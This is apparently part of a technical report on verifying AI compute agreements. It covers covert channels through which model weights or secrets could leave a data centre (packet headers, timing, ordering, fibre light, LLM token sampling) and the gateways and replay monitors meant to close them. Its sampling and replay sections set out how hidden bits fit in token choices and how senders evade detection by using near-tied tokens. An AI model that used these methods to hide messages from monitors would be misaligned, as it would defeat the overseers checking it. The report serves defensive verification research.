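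False alarms are especially awkward under an international agreement. An AI company may have good reasons to write its own network software, so an unfamiliar pattern would be weak evidence of cheating. Detection can also come too late. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed active wardens in the early 2000s, argued that substantial damage may already be done by the time anyone responds to an alarm. This is a particular concern for a secret only a few hundred bits long.

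Removing hidden data avoids these problems because the gateway cleans every packet, whether or not it looks suspicious. Murdoch and Lewis accept that an active warden can remove most or all of the hidden data in TCP/IP headers. A network owner might still prefer a passive warden, they write, because cleaning adds delay, it can require a lot of memory, and the owner may not want users to know they are under suspicion. The third reason does not apply here, since the prover has agreed to the monitoring.

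### Minimal requisite fidelity

The early literature on active wardens was largely theoretical. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) knew of no published system that could stop steganography as it crossed a network, so they built one, which they describe in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. It follows the principle of minimal requisite fidelity, which means preserving a signal only as accurately as its legitimate users need. The warden can destroy any accuracy beyond that, since it could be used to hide data.

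Network protocol specifications describe what each header field does, so Fisk and colleagues argue that a warden can completely eliminate certain channels in headers. In a photograph, a warden can add only as much noise as the picture tolerates. Adding random noise to a header could break the connection.

A gateway can apply this principle field by field. Padding must be the right length, but its content doesn't matter. An identification number only has to distinguish one fragmented packet from another, so it has no function if the gateway forbids fragmentation. An initial sequence number must be unpredictable and both sides must use it consistently, but it needs no particular value. The receive window is harder to clean because it carries real information, although an approximate figure is often good enough.

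It is also safer for a gateway to write a new header for each packet than to clean only the fields that researchers have already exploited. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels that automatically adjust to get past new filters, and such a channel can move to a field that the gateway does not clean. The new header would contain only the values that the connection needs, and the gateway would block any protocol it does not recognise.

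### Three ways to clean a field

The simplest way to clean a header field is to set it to a constant. This suits padding, reserved bits and optional features that nobody uses. It also works for the "time to live", a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through, as long as the value is high enough for the packet to arrive.

The gateway can also recompute a value from the rest of the traffic. For example, the flag that opens a TCP connection should appear only at the start, and the checksum can be calculated from the rest of the packet. Acknowledgements require more work. Xing and colleagues' device records the highest byte number that has passed through and discards acknowledgements below it. If the full acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the device sends one itself.

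Fields that must remain unpredictable need the third remedy, replacing the sender's value with a random number. The table gives the most data a sender could put in each field, which may be much more than the sender could hide from a detector.

| Field | Free bits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet padding | up to 360 per short frame | Set to zero |
| IP type of service | 8 per packet | Set to a constant |
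| IP identification | 16 per packet | Replace with a random value |
| IP header padding | up to 31 per packet | Set to zero |
| TCP header padding | up to 31 per packet | Set to zero |
| IPv6 padding | up to 2,048 per packet | Set to zero |
| TCP initial sequence number | 32 per connection | Replace with a random value and translate |
| TCP acknowledgement number | 11 per packet | Recompute |
| TCP receive window | 16 per packet | Round down, or have the gateway set it |
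| Source port | about 15 per connection | Replace with a random value and translate |
| QUIC connection ID | up to 160 per ID | End the connection outside the gateway |

### Sequence numbers and translation tables

Setting every initial sequence number to zero would remove the hidden data but also make the connections insecure. Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that early versions of TCP used predictable numbers, which allowed attackers to insert their own data into a connection or impersonate one of the parties. A public rule for computing the number has the same weakness. When two machines reuse a connection, a constant number can also make late packets from the old connection look as if they belong to the new one.

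The replacement therefore has to be random. In Cankaya's design, the prover and the verifier jointly generate the random numbers in advance, so packets do not have to wait for them.

The machine that generated the initial sequence number keeps counting from it, while the machine at the other end counts from the replacement, so the gateway has to translate between the two for as long as the connection lasts. Suppose a server inside the data centre generates 5,000 as its initial sequence number and the gateway replaces it with 90,000. The gateway records the difference, 85,000, and adds it to the sequence number of every packet the server sends. After the server has sent 200 bytes, the outside machine acknowledges them with the number 90,201, which marks the next byte due. That number does not match the server's count, so the gateway subtracts 85,000 and passes on 5,201. The outside machine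 also generates an initial sequence number, which the gateway has to replace and translate separately.

Ports need similar treatment. When an outside client opens a connection, the gateway replaces the client's source port with a random one, stores the original and restores it on the replies. It also checks that the server replies from the port that the client contacted, since the server could otherwise signal by using a different one. When the data centre opens the connection, the data centre is the client, and the gateway has to hide its choice of port. Cankaya and colleagues propose a separate table for each case, with entries identified by the addresses and ports at both ends.

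They estimate that a TCP connection needs about 200 bytes of memory in these tables, so 200,000 connections would need about 40 MB. The number of connections depends on the data centre's design. A cluster that produces 200 million tokens a second, and takes about 30 milliseconds per token in each answer, would be writing about six million answers at once. With one connection per answer, the tables would take up about 1.2 GB. Cankaya and colleagues expect only about a thousand simultaneous connections, so the front-end servers would have to send thousands of users' answers over each one. Combining answers also reduces the capacity for hidden data, because opening fewer connections leaves fewer ports and sequence numbers to choose.

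### NetWarden

Cleaning every header is useful only if the gateway can keep up with the traffic. NetWarden, built by Xing and colleagues, runs on a programmable switch, a network switch whose owner can change how it processes packets. The switch handles simple operations in hardware, such as replacing a field or adding an offset, and sends slower tasks, such as delaying packets, to ordinary processors.

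Xing and colleagues tested NetWarden on a physical switch with 32 ports of 100 Gbit/s each. With the defences running, a port carried 99.98 Gbit/s, and the defences added 3 to 101 nanoseconds of delay. The switch had enough memory to track 200,000 connections. These results show that speed is not a serious obstacle to cleaning most headers.

NetWarden eliminated the channels in the identification number, the initial sequence number and the acknowledgements. It reduced the channel in the receive window from 16 bits per packet to 2 by clearing the field's lower bits. Clearing them understates how much data the machine can accept, which cut the speed of a long transfer by 40%. NetWarden compensates by overstating the figure in other packets and storing any data that arrives too early. With this correction, the average transfer took 0.4% longer than normal, compared with 28.4% longer without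 it.

Two bits per packet is still far too much for an AI data centre. At 200 million packets a second, that is 400 Mbit/s. Even with 100 tokens in each packet, it would be 4 Mbit/s. A stricter gateway could end each TCP connection itself and open a new one on the other side. It would then set the window and write the acknowledgements without using the prover's values. But it would have to store data until the other side confirmed receipt. At 300 Gbit/s, with a tenth of a second for each confirmation, that would take about 4 GB of memory, a modest amount for a server.

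NetWarden could also handle at most 1,200 new connections a second. That is only just enough for the port examples above, although long-lived connections would ease the problem. The part of the system that stores packets began to lose data above 4.5 Gbit/s. Xing and colleagues traced this limit to the packet-capture software and expected a faster connection to raise it.

### Work since NetWarden

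Most newer work concerns where to put the cleaning devices and who can trust them. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, study how to deploy wardens as software in large networks. They point out that a general defence is hard to design because each countermeasure depends closely on the hiding method. An AI data centre has an advantage over the open internet here, because an agreement could restrict its external links to a few simple protocols.

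The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues applies header cleaning to AI verification. It is designed for two parties that do not trust each other, whereas NetWarden's developers assumed that the network's owner trusts the switch. So far the gateway exists only as a Python simulation, which processed about 39 Mbit/s. A large cluster could need nearly 8,000 times that speed, which Cankaya and colleagues expect to reach with specialised hardware or by dividing the traffic among many devices. They cite a Google system in which a single server processes 37 Gbit/s of internet traffic in software, though that system does not remove covert channels.

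The gateway must leave some header values unchanged because the network cannot deliver packets without them. If a data centre can contact any of 1,024 outside addresses, its choice of address carries 10 bits each time it opens a connection. An agreement could instead limit the data centre to answering outside requests and contacting a short list of approved addresses in a fixed order.

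## How can the timing, order and light of packets carry hidden data?

Cleaning a packet's header doesn't stop the sender from choosing when the packet leaves. Suppose a server normally sends one packet every millisecond. It could wait 1.1 milliseconds to signal a one and 0.9 milliseconds to signal a zero. An accomplice who can time the packets, perhaps at a router just outside the gateway, would read one bit from each gap, or about 1,000 bits per second. The packets contain exactly what an honest server would send, so hashing and replay would not detect the message.

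A sender can also hide data in the order of the packets or in properties of the light that carries them through the fibre. Both methods can carry far more data than this simple timing code.

### Noise and capacity

If congestion changes the gaps between packets by more than the difference between the sender's two delays, the receiver starts to misread bits. The sender can compensate with longer gaps or an error-correcting code, but either one slows the transmission.

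In *IP Covert Timing Channels* (2004), Cabuk, Brodley and Shields measured this trade-off on a connection between two American universities, twelve network hops apart. Their program divided time into equal intervals and sent a packet for a one and nothing for a zero. With 60-millisecond intervals, it sent about 16.7 bit/s and nearly 98% of the characters arrived correctly. With 80-millisecond intervals, every character arrived correctly on a normal day, but only 82% did when the network was congested.

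There is also a theoretical answer to how much timing can carry. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, analysed a single queue, such as packets waiting at a router. The sender chooses when each packet joins the queue, and the receiver sees only when it leaves. The noise comes from variation in the time the router takes to handle each packet. Suppose that the router can handle μ packets per second on average, the sender supplies λ packets per second, and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. The capacity is then

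C = λ ln(μ/λ)

in nats per second, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A sender that supplies few packets has few events to time. One that supplies too many creates a long queue, and the packets then leave one after another regardless of when they arrived. The best rate is λ = μ/e, or about 37% of what the router can handle. At that rate, the channel carries 1/e nats, or about 0.53 bits, in the average time it takes to handle one packet.

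Anantharam and Verdú proved that, for a given average handling time, exponentially distributed handling times give the sender the lowest capacity. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry 62.5 million packets of 200 bytes each second, so even with exponential handling times, packet timing can carry about 33 Mbit/s of hidden data. In practice the figure would be lower, because it assumes that the receiver can time packets to within nanoseconds and that no other queue on the path disturbs their timing.

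The result also explains why adding random delays is a weak defence. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú showed that a sender can still communicate at a positive rate when the queue is designed to add time to each packet. Doubling the average handling time only halves the rate their method guarantees. Cabuk and colleagues point out that a sender who expects random delays can use intervals so long that the delays don't matter.

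### Gaps too small for software to see

Software can measure long gaps between packets, but only the hardware can detect much smaller changes. On a 10 Gbit/s Ethernet link, each bit lasts 100 picoseconds, or a tenth of a billionth of a second. The hardware fills the gaps between packets with "idle" characters of seven or eight bits and does not pass them on to the software. In *PHY Covert Channels*, Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014) used a special network card to control every bit on the link and hid data by adding or removing idle characters.

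In one experiment, researchers sent 1,518-byte packets at 1 Gbit/s, or one every 12.2 microseconds. Each packet carried one hidden bit, giving a hidden data rate of 81 kbit/s. The packets travelled thousands of miles across a US research network, through nine routing hops and alongside other traffic. Fewer than 10% of the hidden bits arrived wrong.

Larger changes to the gaps produced fewer errors. In slides on the same work, also titled *PHY Covert Channels*, Weatherspoon, Lee and Wang (2016) report that 8.9% of bits were wrong when the sender lengthened or shortened each gap by 1.6 microseconds. Doubling the change cut the error rate to 1.3%, and halving it raised the rate to 28%. If the errors are independent, an ideal error-correcting code could turn 81 kbit/s with 8.9% errors into about 46 kbit/s of reliable data. That is about nine times MIRI's example ceiling of 5 kbit/s, from a single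 link running at a tenth of its capacity.

When Lee and colleagues call the channel virtually invisible, they mean to software on ordinary servers. The observer in their threat model has a standard server and network card, but a verifier could use better equipment. Cankaya and colleagues note that stock exchanges already use network taps that record precise arrival times, partly because some traders try to hide what they are doing. Such a tap would easily reveal a change of 1.6 microseconds in a perfectly regular stream, but the change would be harder to recognise in ordinary traffic, where the gaps between packets already vary.

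### Statistical detection

A verifier that can measure the gaps accurately still has to decide which are suspicious. Cabuk and colleagues' channel produced only a few distinct gap lengths, because each gap was a whole number of intervals. To detect this, they sorted the gaps in samples of 2,000 packets and measured how many were almost the same length as the next one in the sorted list. The test flagged every sample from the basic channel, but also 10% of the legitimate samples. When they replaced half of the covert traffic with normal web traffic, the test missed about 87% of the samples, but the hidden data rate also halved.

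Gianvecchio and Wang, in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, combined two tests based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first uses how often each length of gap between packets occurs. The second, based on conditional entropy, measures how well the preceding gaps predict the next one. They set both tests to raise false alarms on about 1% of samples of legitimate traffic, and tried them on four covert channels.

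| How the channel chooses its gaps | Caught by entropy test | Caught by conditional entropy test |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a packet for a one, nothing for a zero | 100% | 100% |
| Replays gaps recorded from honest traffic, in a new order | 2% | 100% |
| Generates gaps from a statistical model of honest traffic | 55% | 95% |
| Slightly delays packets triggered by a person's typing | 100% | 4% |

One covert channel replays recorded gaps between packets. The gaps have normal lengths but lose the natural relationship between one gap and the next, so a test of that relationship catches the channel and a test of lengths misses it. The reverse is true of a channel that adds small delays to typing, which slightly changes the lengths but preserves the relationship. Used together, the two tests caught at least 95% of the samples from every channel.

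These results are good for an office network but less useful for an AI data centre. The tests need a large sample, and data escapes while the verifier collects it. Reliably detecting the replay channel took about 1,000 gaps. Each gap carries one bit, so that is enough to leak three 256-bit encryption keys. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also far too high for a fast link. At 62.5 million packets a second, testing every group of 2,000 would produce about 300 false alarms a second. The verifier could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more real channels. The tests also need so much computation that *Real-Time GPU-based Timing Channel Detection using Entropy* proposes running them on graphics processors.

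A sender can also design a channel to evade the tests. *Liquid*, from 2009, is a timing channel built to resist entropy-based detection. Gianvecchio and Wang acknowledge that if the gaps between packets in honest traffic are independent random draws from a fixed distribution, a sender can generate the gaps from encrypted data instead of random numbers, and no practical test will detect the difference. In a data centre, the prover also writes the software that produces the "honest" traffic, so it can influence what the verifier learns to treat as normal.

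### Counting packets

The gateway can control packet timing itself instead of trying to detect hidden data. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, it stores outgoing packets for a short period, called a window, and then releases them at the full speed of the link, so the gateway rather than the sender sets the gaps between packets.

The sender can still choose how many packets to supply in each window. For a 10-millisecond window on a 100 Gbit/s link, with packets of about 200 bytes:

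100 Gbit/s × 0.01 s = 1 Gbit = 125 MB

125 MB ÷ 200 bytes = 625,000 packets

log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits per window

With 100 windows a second, the packet count can carry about 1.9 kbit/s. *CONNECTION* (Soderi and De Nicola, 2024) uses a related method that hides data in changes to the bit rate of traffic across a wide-area network.

The 1.9 kbit/s rate is below MIRI's ceiling, but it applies to only one link. A site that sends 300 Gbit/s needs at least three such links, whose packet counts could together carry 5.8 kbit/s. Longer windows lower the rate because the count grows with the length of the window, while the number of bits needed to write it down grows much more slowly. With 100-millisecond windows, each link's count carries about 23 bits ten times a second, or 230 bit/s.

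### Ordering packets

The order in which packets leave can carry much more. Three distinguishable packets, A, B and C, can leave in six different orders, so their order carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In general, n distinguishable packets have n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) and can carry

log₂(n!) bits

A sender can encode about 8,500 bits in the order of 1,000 distinguishable packets, but only about 10 bits by choosing how many packets to send, from zero to 1,000.

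Gianvecchio and Wang describe two such channels that researchers have built. One, called Cloak, hides data in how packets from several connections are arranged. The other chooses its reorderings to evade the usual measures of packet disorder. Most work on covert channels assumes that the sender controls a single connection, but Cankaya and colleagues point out that the operator of an AI data centre controls all the connections and can decide how to interleave their packets on the outgoing link.

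Suppose that 1,000 connections share the link and each sends 625 packets per window. The gateway can use sequence numbers to restore the order within a connection, so the operator can choose only which connection goes next. That choice is worth almost 10 bits per packet:

62.5 million packets/s × about 10 bits ≈ 620 Mbit/s

At this rate, the operator could export a 70 GB model in about 15 minutes. The rate is an upper limit because it assumes a full link and a receiver close enough to see the packets before other equipment reorders them. Even so, a gateway that controls the gaps between packets but not their order would leave most of the problem unsolved.

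### Fixing the schedule

Cankaya and colleagues propose closing these channels in three steps. The gateway stores the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. It sends the same number of packets for every connection in every window. Finally, it sends the connections' packets in an order it sets itself.

For example, suppose three connections, A, B and C, may each send two packets per window. The gateway always sends packets in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. If B has three packets ready, the third waits for the next window. If B has only one, the gateway sends a dummy packet in B's second slot. Someone watching the cable would see the same pattern however the server behaved.

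The schedule has to cover every connection on the link, including those of other customers. *Sneak-Peek* (Tahir, 2015) demonstrated a channel between two cloud customers whose machines the network blocked from contacting each other. One sent bursts of traffic through a shared switch, and the other read the message from the delays this caused in its own packets. A secret job with no outside connection could send data out the same way, by delaying another customer's answers. The gateway would smooth out short delays, but packets delayed past the end of a window would miss their slots.

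Dummy packets raise a further difficulty. They hide the number of real packets from someone who can only watch the cable, but the machine that receives them must be able to recognise and discard them. In this design, that machine is the prover's own front-end server. The prover could therefore send a message by choosing how many of each connection's slots to fill with real data. With 1,000 connections and 625 slots each:

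1,000 × log₂ 626 ≈ 9,300 bits per window, or 930 kbit/s

The gateway could close this channel by holding each answer until a fixed time after the request arrived and then releasing it at a constant rate. The number of real packets would then depend only on the length of the answer, which replay can check. But users would have to wait for the whole answer to be ready instead of reading the words as the model writes them.

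### The cost of re-timing

Without that extra step, the delay is modest. A packet usually waits no longer than one window, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding between 10 and 100 milliseconds. A model may take about 30 milliseconds to produce each token, so a person using a chatbot would hardly notice a delay near 10 milliseconds. The delay would matter more for a program that makes hundreds of requests in sequence.

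The storage needed is also small. A 10-millisecond window on a 100 Gbit/s link needs 125 MB of memory, and a 100-millisecond window needs 1.25 GB. Speed is a bigger engineering problem, as it was for the part of NetWarden that stored packets.

Dummy traffic keeps the link full at all times. A site with 300 Gbit/s of external capacity would send 150 Gbit/s of dummy packets whenever demand fell to half of that capacity. The front-end servers can discard these packets before they reach the internet, because the gateway sits just inside those servers. The operator would pay mainly for extra capacity on short cables within the site.

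### Opening and closing connections

A fixed schedule applies only while a connection is open. Cankaya and colleagues expect the remaining timing channel to come from the prover's choice of when to open and close connections, but they do not estimate its size.

Suppose the prover closes and reopens one of 1,000 connections each second. It can choose which connection to close and in which of the 100 windows, which gives 100,000 possibilities, or about 17 bits. At 17 bit/s, exporting a 70 GB model would take about a thousand years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 15 seconds.

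The verifier could reduce this rate by allowing changes only at set times. If the prover could change its connections once an hour, choosing which of the 1,000 to keep open would carry at most 1,000 bits an hour, or 0.28 bit/s. A better solution is to keep the front-end servers' shared connections open permanently, which is possible because they do not have to open and close with each user's visit.

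### Hidden signals in the light

The light in a fibre-optic cable can also carry hidden data, without any change to the packets or their arrangement. A simple link represents ones and zeros by changing only the light's brightness. A modified transmitter could also change the light's phase (the position of the wave in its cycle) or polarisation (the direction in which the wave oscillates), or add a second signal at another wavelength. A receiver that measures only the brightness at the expected wavelength would miss all of these.

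*Steganographic Communication via Spread Optical Noise* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates a fast channel of this type. Optical amplifiers add faint random light to a signal at many wavelengths. Ma and colleagues used a narrow band of this noise, centred on 1,530 nanometres, to carry hidden data alongside an ordinary signal at 1,550 nanometres. A filter spread each hidden pulse over time so that it blended into the remaining noise, and the receiver used a matching filter to compress the pulses again.

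The hidden channel transferred files between two computers at 258 Mbit/s over 25 km of fibre, and at 238 Mbit/s over 50 km with an extra amplifier. At the lower speed, a 70 GB model would take about 40 minutes to transfer. The ordinary signal continued to work with little interference.

Ma and colleagues then trained a machine-learning program to tell whether the noise contained data, but it did no better than guessing. The test was limited to 180 samples, and the program used only the distribution of brightness. To recover the data, an eavesdropper would have to find the right band and filter setting. Ma and colleagues estimate that a random guess would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. They argue that data on a fast link passes too quickly for a second attempt, and that the users could keep changing the settings. But if the settings stayed the same, a verifier that monitored the link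 for months could easily make 1,000 attempts.

The evidence for polarisation is less directly relevant. In *Towards polarization steganography*, Tena-Piñon, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) hid shapes in laser beams whose polarisation varied across their width, then recovered the shapes with a matching mask. Polarisation can therefore hide information, but an ordinary long-distance fibre would not preserve such a pattern.

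### Regenerating the signal

The verifier can remove these signals without finding them. A receiver at the boundary can convert the incoming light into electrical bits, and a new laser can send those bits onward. MIRI describes the aim as letting none of the light produced by the prover leave the enclosure. Hidden changes in phase or polarisation and extra wavelengths disappear because the new laser reproduces only the bits. The verifier must control the conversion equipment, since the prover could otherwise add a hidden signal to the new light.

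Converting light into electrical signals and back does not remove a timing channel unless the device also stores the packets and releases them on its own schedule. Routers routinely do this conversion, yet the channel built by Lee and colleagues still worked across nine routing hops. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues both converts the signal and retimes the packets, because it receives, stores and resends each one.

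The extra cost is small for external links. MIRI estimates that each group of eight racks needs only a handful of transceivers, the devices that convert between light and electrical signals, at a few hundred dollars each. This assumes that the group can answer users' requests on its own. Training a large model requires much faster links between groups, so each group needs hundreds of high-performance transceivers. MIRI estimates their cost at a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost.

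Where conversion is too expensive, MIRI suggests passive taps that divert some of the light to a sensor. One sensor could switch at random among many fibres, looking for unexpected wavelengths or other unusual signals. The verifier would keep the sensor's exact capabilities secret, so that the prover could not be sure which signals were safe. This could deter a prover that fears exposure, but a passive tap does not remove a hidden signal from the fibre. Unusual brightness was not enough to expose the channel that Ma and colleagues built, so the verifier would also need to look for other signs.

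## How much can be hidden in a model's outputs?

A gateway can overwrite a packet's header and control when the packet leaves, but it can't reword a chatbot's answer without risking the quality of the service. Language models generate text partly by random sampling, and an operator that controls the sampling can use it to send data.

### How a model picks the next token

For each new token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

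pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

Here ℓᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. When T is close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Raising T increases the chance of picking another token. The software usually discards the least likely tokens, draws one of the rest at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

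The random numbers for the draw come from a program that expands a starting number, called a seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same series.

Suppose the next word is "cold" with a probability of 50%, "grey" with 25% and "wet" with 25%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks "cold" if the number is below 0.5, "grey" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and "wet" if it is higher. An operator could replace the random number with encrypted data, which looks just as random. An accomplice with a copy of the model can work out which range the number fell in, which gives one bit for "cold" and two bits for either of the other words. The average is 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the choice:

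H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy limits how much a sender can hide without changing how often each word appears. A word can carry several hidden bits if the model had many plausible words to choose from, but almost none if the model was almost certain to choose that word.

### Why reading the text is not enough

In this example, each word still appears exactly as often as it would in text with no hidden message, so statistical tests on the text cannot detect the message. Some filters flag long strings of digits, or text to which a second language model assigns low probability. These can catch a sender who pastes in raw data, but not one who chooses words according to the model's own probabilities.

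Cryptographers proved a general version of this in 2002. If ordinary encryption is possible, then for any practical test there is a way to hide messages in text so that the text triggers the test hardly more often than innocent text does. The general method is slow, but newer methods designed for language models are practical and come close to the entropy limit.

The verifier can instead check how the operator produced the text. With the model, the prompt and the seed, it can recompute which token the software should have picked at each step.

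### Replaying with a shared seed

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a check of this kind for AI companies. They assume that an attacker has taken over the servers that run a model and wants to send out its weights by hiding them in the answers. The attacker can change any answer, and an outside accomplice can send any prompt. A separate server that the company trusts replays a random sample of answers from a log of prompts, answers and seeds.

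The method works only if every answer matches a request, the log is complete and hard to alter, and the attacker cannot predict which answers the company will check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume there are no other hidden channels, such as packet timing.

Their scenario treats the company as the victim, but under an international agreement it would be the suspect, so the gateway's hashes would replace the company's log and the replay would run in the sealed facility that Cankaya proposes. The operator also must not choose the seeds, because it could then produce each answer twice with different seeds and send whichever version it preferred. Each answer would carry one hidden bit, and both versions would pass the replay. The two parties could prevent this by generating the seeds jointly, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for header fields.

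Replaying a recorded answer is three to ten times faster than generating it, according to Rinberg and colleagues. The model generates one token at a time, but it can process a finished answer in a single pass and compute the scores for every position at once. Because the model processes the recorded text instead of generating its own, one mismatch does not affect the rest of the comparison.

If the arithmetic were exactly repeatable, the seed would determine every token, and the operator could not hide data in the choice of tokens.

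### Rounding errors and near-ties

In practice, replay is slightly inexact because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

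GPUs split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). The batch size changes from moment to moment with demand. In a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

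Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. Only one next token appeared at about 95% of the points in the texts, and two appeared at most of the others. For a smaller model run on their own, more controlled equipment, the share of points with only one next token was 99.8%.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, handle this by measuring how large each mismatch is. Many systems pick a token by adding a random number gᵢ, generated from the seed, to each score. The token with the highest total, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, wins. This gives the same probabilities as the method in the weather example. The verifier adds the same random numbers to its own scores. If its winner is token v and the recorded token is c, the margin is

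δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

The margin is zero when the tokens match. It is small when the two totals are almost tied, in which case a rounding error could have reversed their order. A large margin is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on two types of GPU, with about a million tokens for each set-up. Over 98% of the tokens matched. The method detected a model with weights compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect smaller changes. When the honest runs of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came from different types of GPU, the average margin could not reliably detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1. A verifier that accepts a wider variety of hardware and software as honest therefore leaves more room for cheating.

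### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

Rinberg and colleagues use the margin to estimate the probability that the recorded token came from an honest run with the given seed. They then sort tokens into three classes and calculate the most data each token could carry.

| Class | Likely, given the seed? | Among the model's top choices? | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Either | log₂ of the number of tokens that would pass |
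| Suspicious | No | Yes | 3 bits, if the cut-off is the top 8 |
| Dangerous | No | No | about 17 bits |

Usually only one token would pass as safe, so a safe token carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If two would pass, it carries one bit. The calculation counts every choice that would not trigger the alarm, so it does not require guessing the sender's method.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the amount of hidden data that could escape detection was below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. They say this would slow an attacker at least 200-fold, so stealing a model that would otherwise take one day would take over 200.

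They report the false positive rate inconsistently, as less than 1 in 100 tokens in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in the list of contributions. If false alarms are independent, over 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at a rate of 1 in 100, compared with about 5% at 1 in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower rate.

The 200-fold figure also overstates how much the defence slows a sender, because it compares the leak with a sender who can choose any token in the vocabulary, which would produce gibberish. If fluent text has room for one hidden bit per token, for example, cutting that to 0.1 bits slows the sender only tenfold. This does not affect the 0.5% limit itself.

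### From 0.5% to 40 Mbit/s

Cankaya and colleagues use the 0.5% limit to estimate the leak from a whole data centre. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a completely free choice of token would carry

log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17 bits

and 0.5% of that is about 0.09 bits, which they round to 0.1. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 = 400 million tokens/s

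400 million tokens/s × 0.1 bits = 40 Mbit/s

That is enough to export a 1 TB model in under three days.

The estimate assumes that every GPU is answering requests at full speed and that the operator controls every answer. The GPUs are unlikely to run at full speed around the clock. A cluster half the size, with each GPU producing 1,000 tokens per second, would leak 10 Mbit/s. The second assumption is more plausible, because the operator runs the front-end servers just outside the gateway and can read every answer there, whoever sent the request.

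The figure of 0.1 bits comes from one fairly small model answering ordinary chat prompts, so it may not hold for larger models or other kinds of text. An accomplice could also choose prompts that make the model's next word harder to predict. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that such prompts can double the capacity, which would raise the worst case to about 80 Mbit/s.

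Hiding the seed from the accomplice might lower the limit. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of tokens have two acceptable choices and the rest have one. If the accomplice does not know the seed, and the operator has no time to search through many possible answers, the limit falls to about 0.02 bits per token, or 8 Mbit/s for the same cluster. The researchers call this a simplified model because a sender might find prompts with more of these choices.

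All of these figures are far above MIRI's example ceiling of 5 kbit/s. To stay within that limit, a cluster producing 400 million tokens per second could leak at most one bit per 80,000 tokens.

### Slow leaks

The limit of 0.1 bits also assumes that the verifier can act on the alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested how a verifier performs over a long series of answers. In honest replays of four models, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens did not match, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch.

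They began with a rule that raised the alarm at the first dangerous token, using the classes defined by Rinberg and colleagues. The rule raised a false alarm within 250 answers in at least 98% of the honest series. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens would have this effect, because 250 answers contained at least 50,000 tokens. The rule also missed one kind of leak entirely, because the sender used only tokens that ranked among the model's top choices. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this tests one simple way to use their classes.

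Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues then built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It estimates how often honest answers contain mismatches of different sizes and raises the alarm when a series contains too many. By design, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs, provided the prompts and equipment stay the same, and it raised none in the tests.

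When the sender did not know the seed, the monitor caught it after 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. A sender who knows the seed can limit its changes to tokens that are nearly tied, where honest mismatches are common. With one model, the monitor always caught such a sender leaking 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token in 1,000 simulated series of 250 answers each. At that rate, the large cluster would leak 12 Mbit/s.

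A data centre's servers need the seeds to pick tokens, so its operator would probably know the seeds unless a separate device picked the tokens. The verifier could replay many more than 250 answers, but this helps only if the leak pushes mismatches above the rate the monitor accepts as honest. The surer remedy is to eliminate honest mismatches, so that any mismatch is evidence of a problem.

### Making replay exact

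One way to make exact replay possible is to make the result independent of the batch size. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published software that always adds numbers in the same order, which reduced the model's speed by about 20%. DeepSeek did the same for its V4 models in 2026 and reported minimal overhead. V4 is a large commercial model, so exact replay is no longer limited to small experiments.

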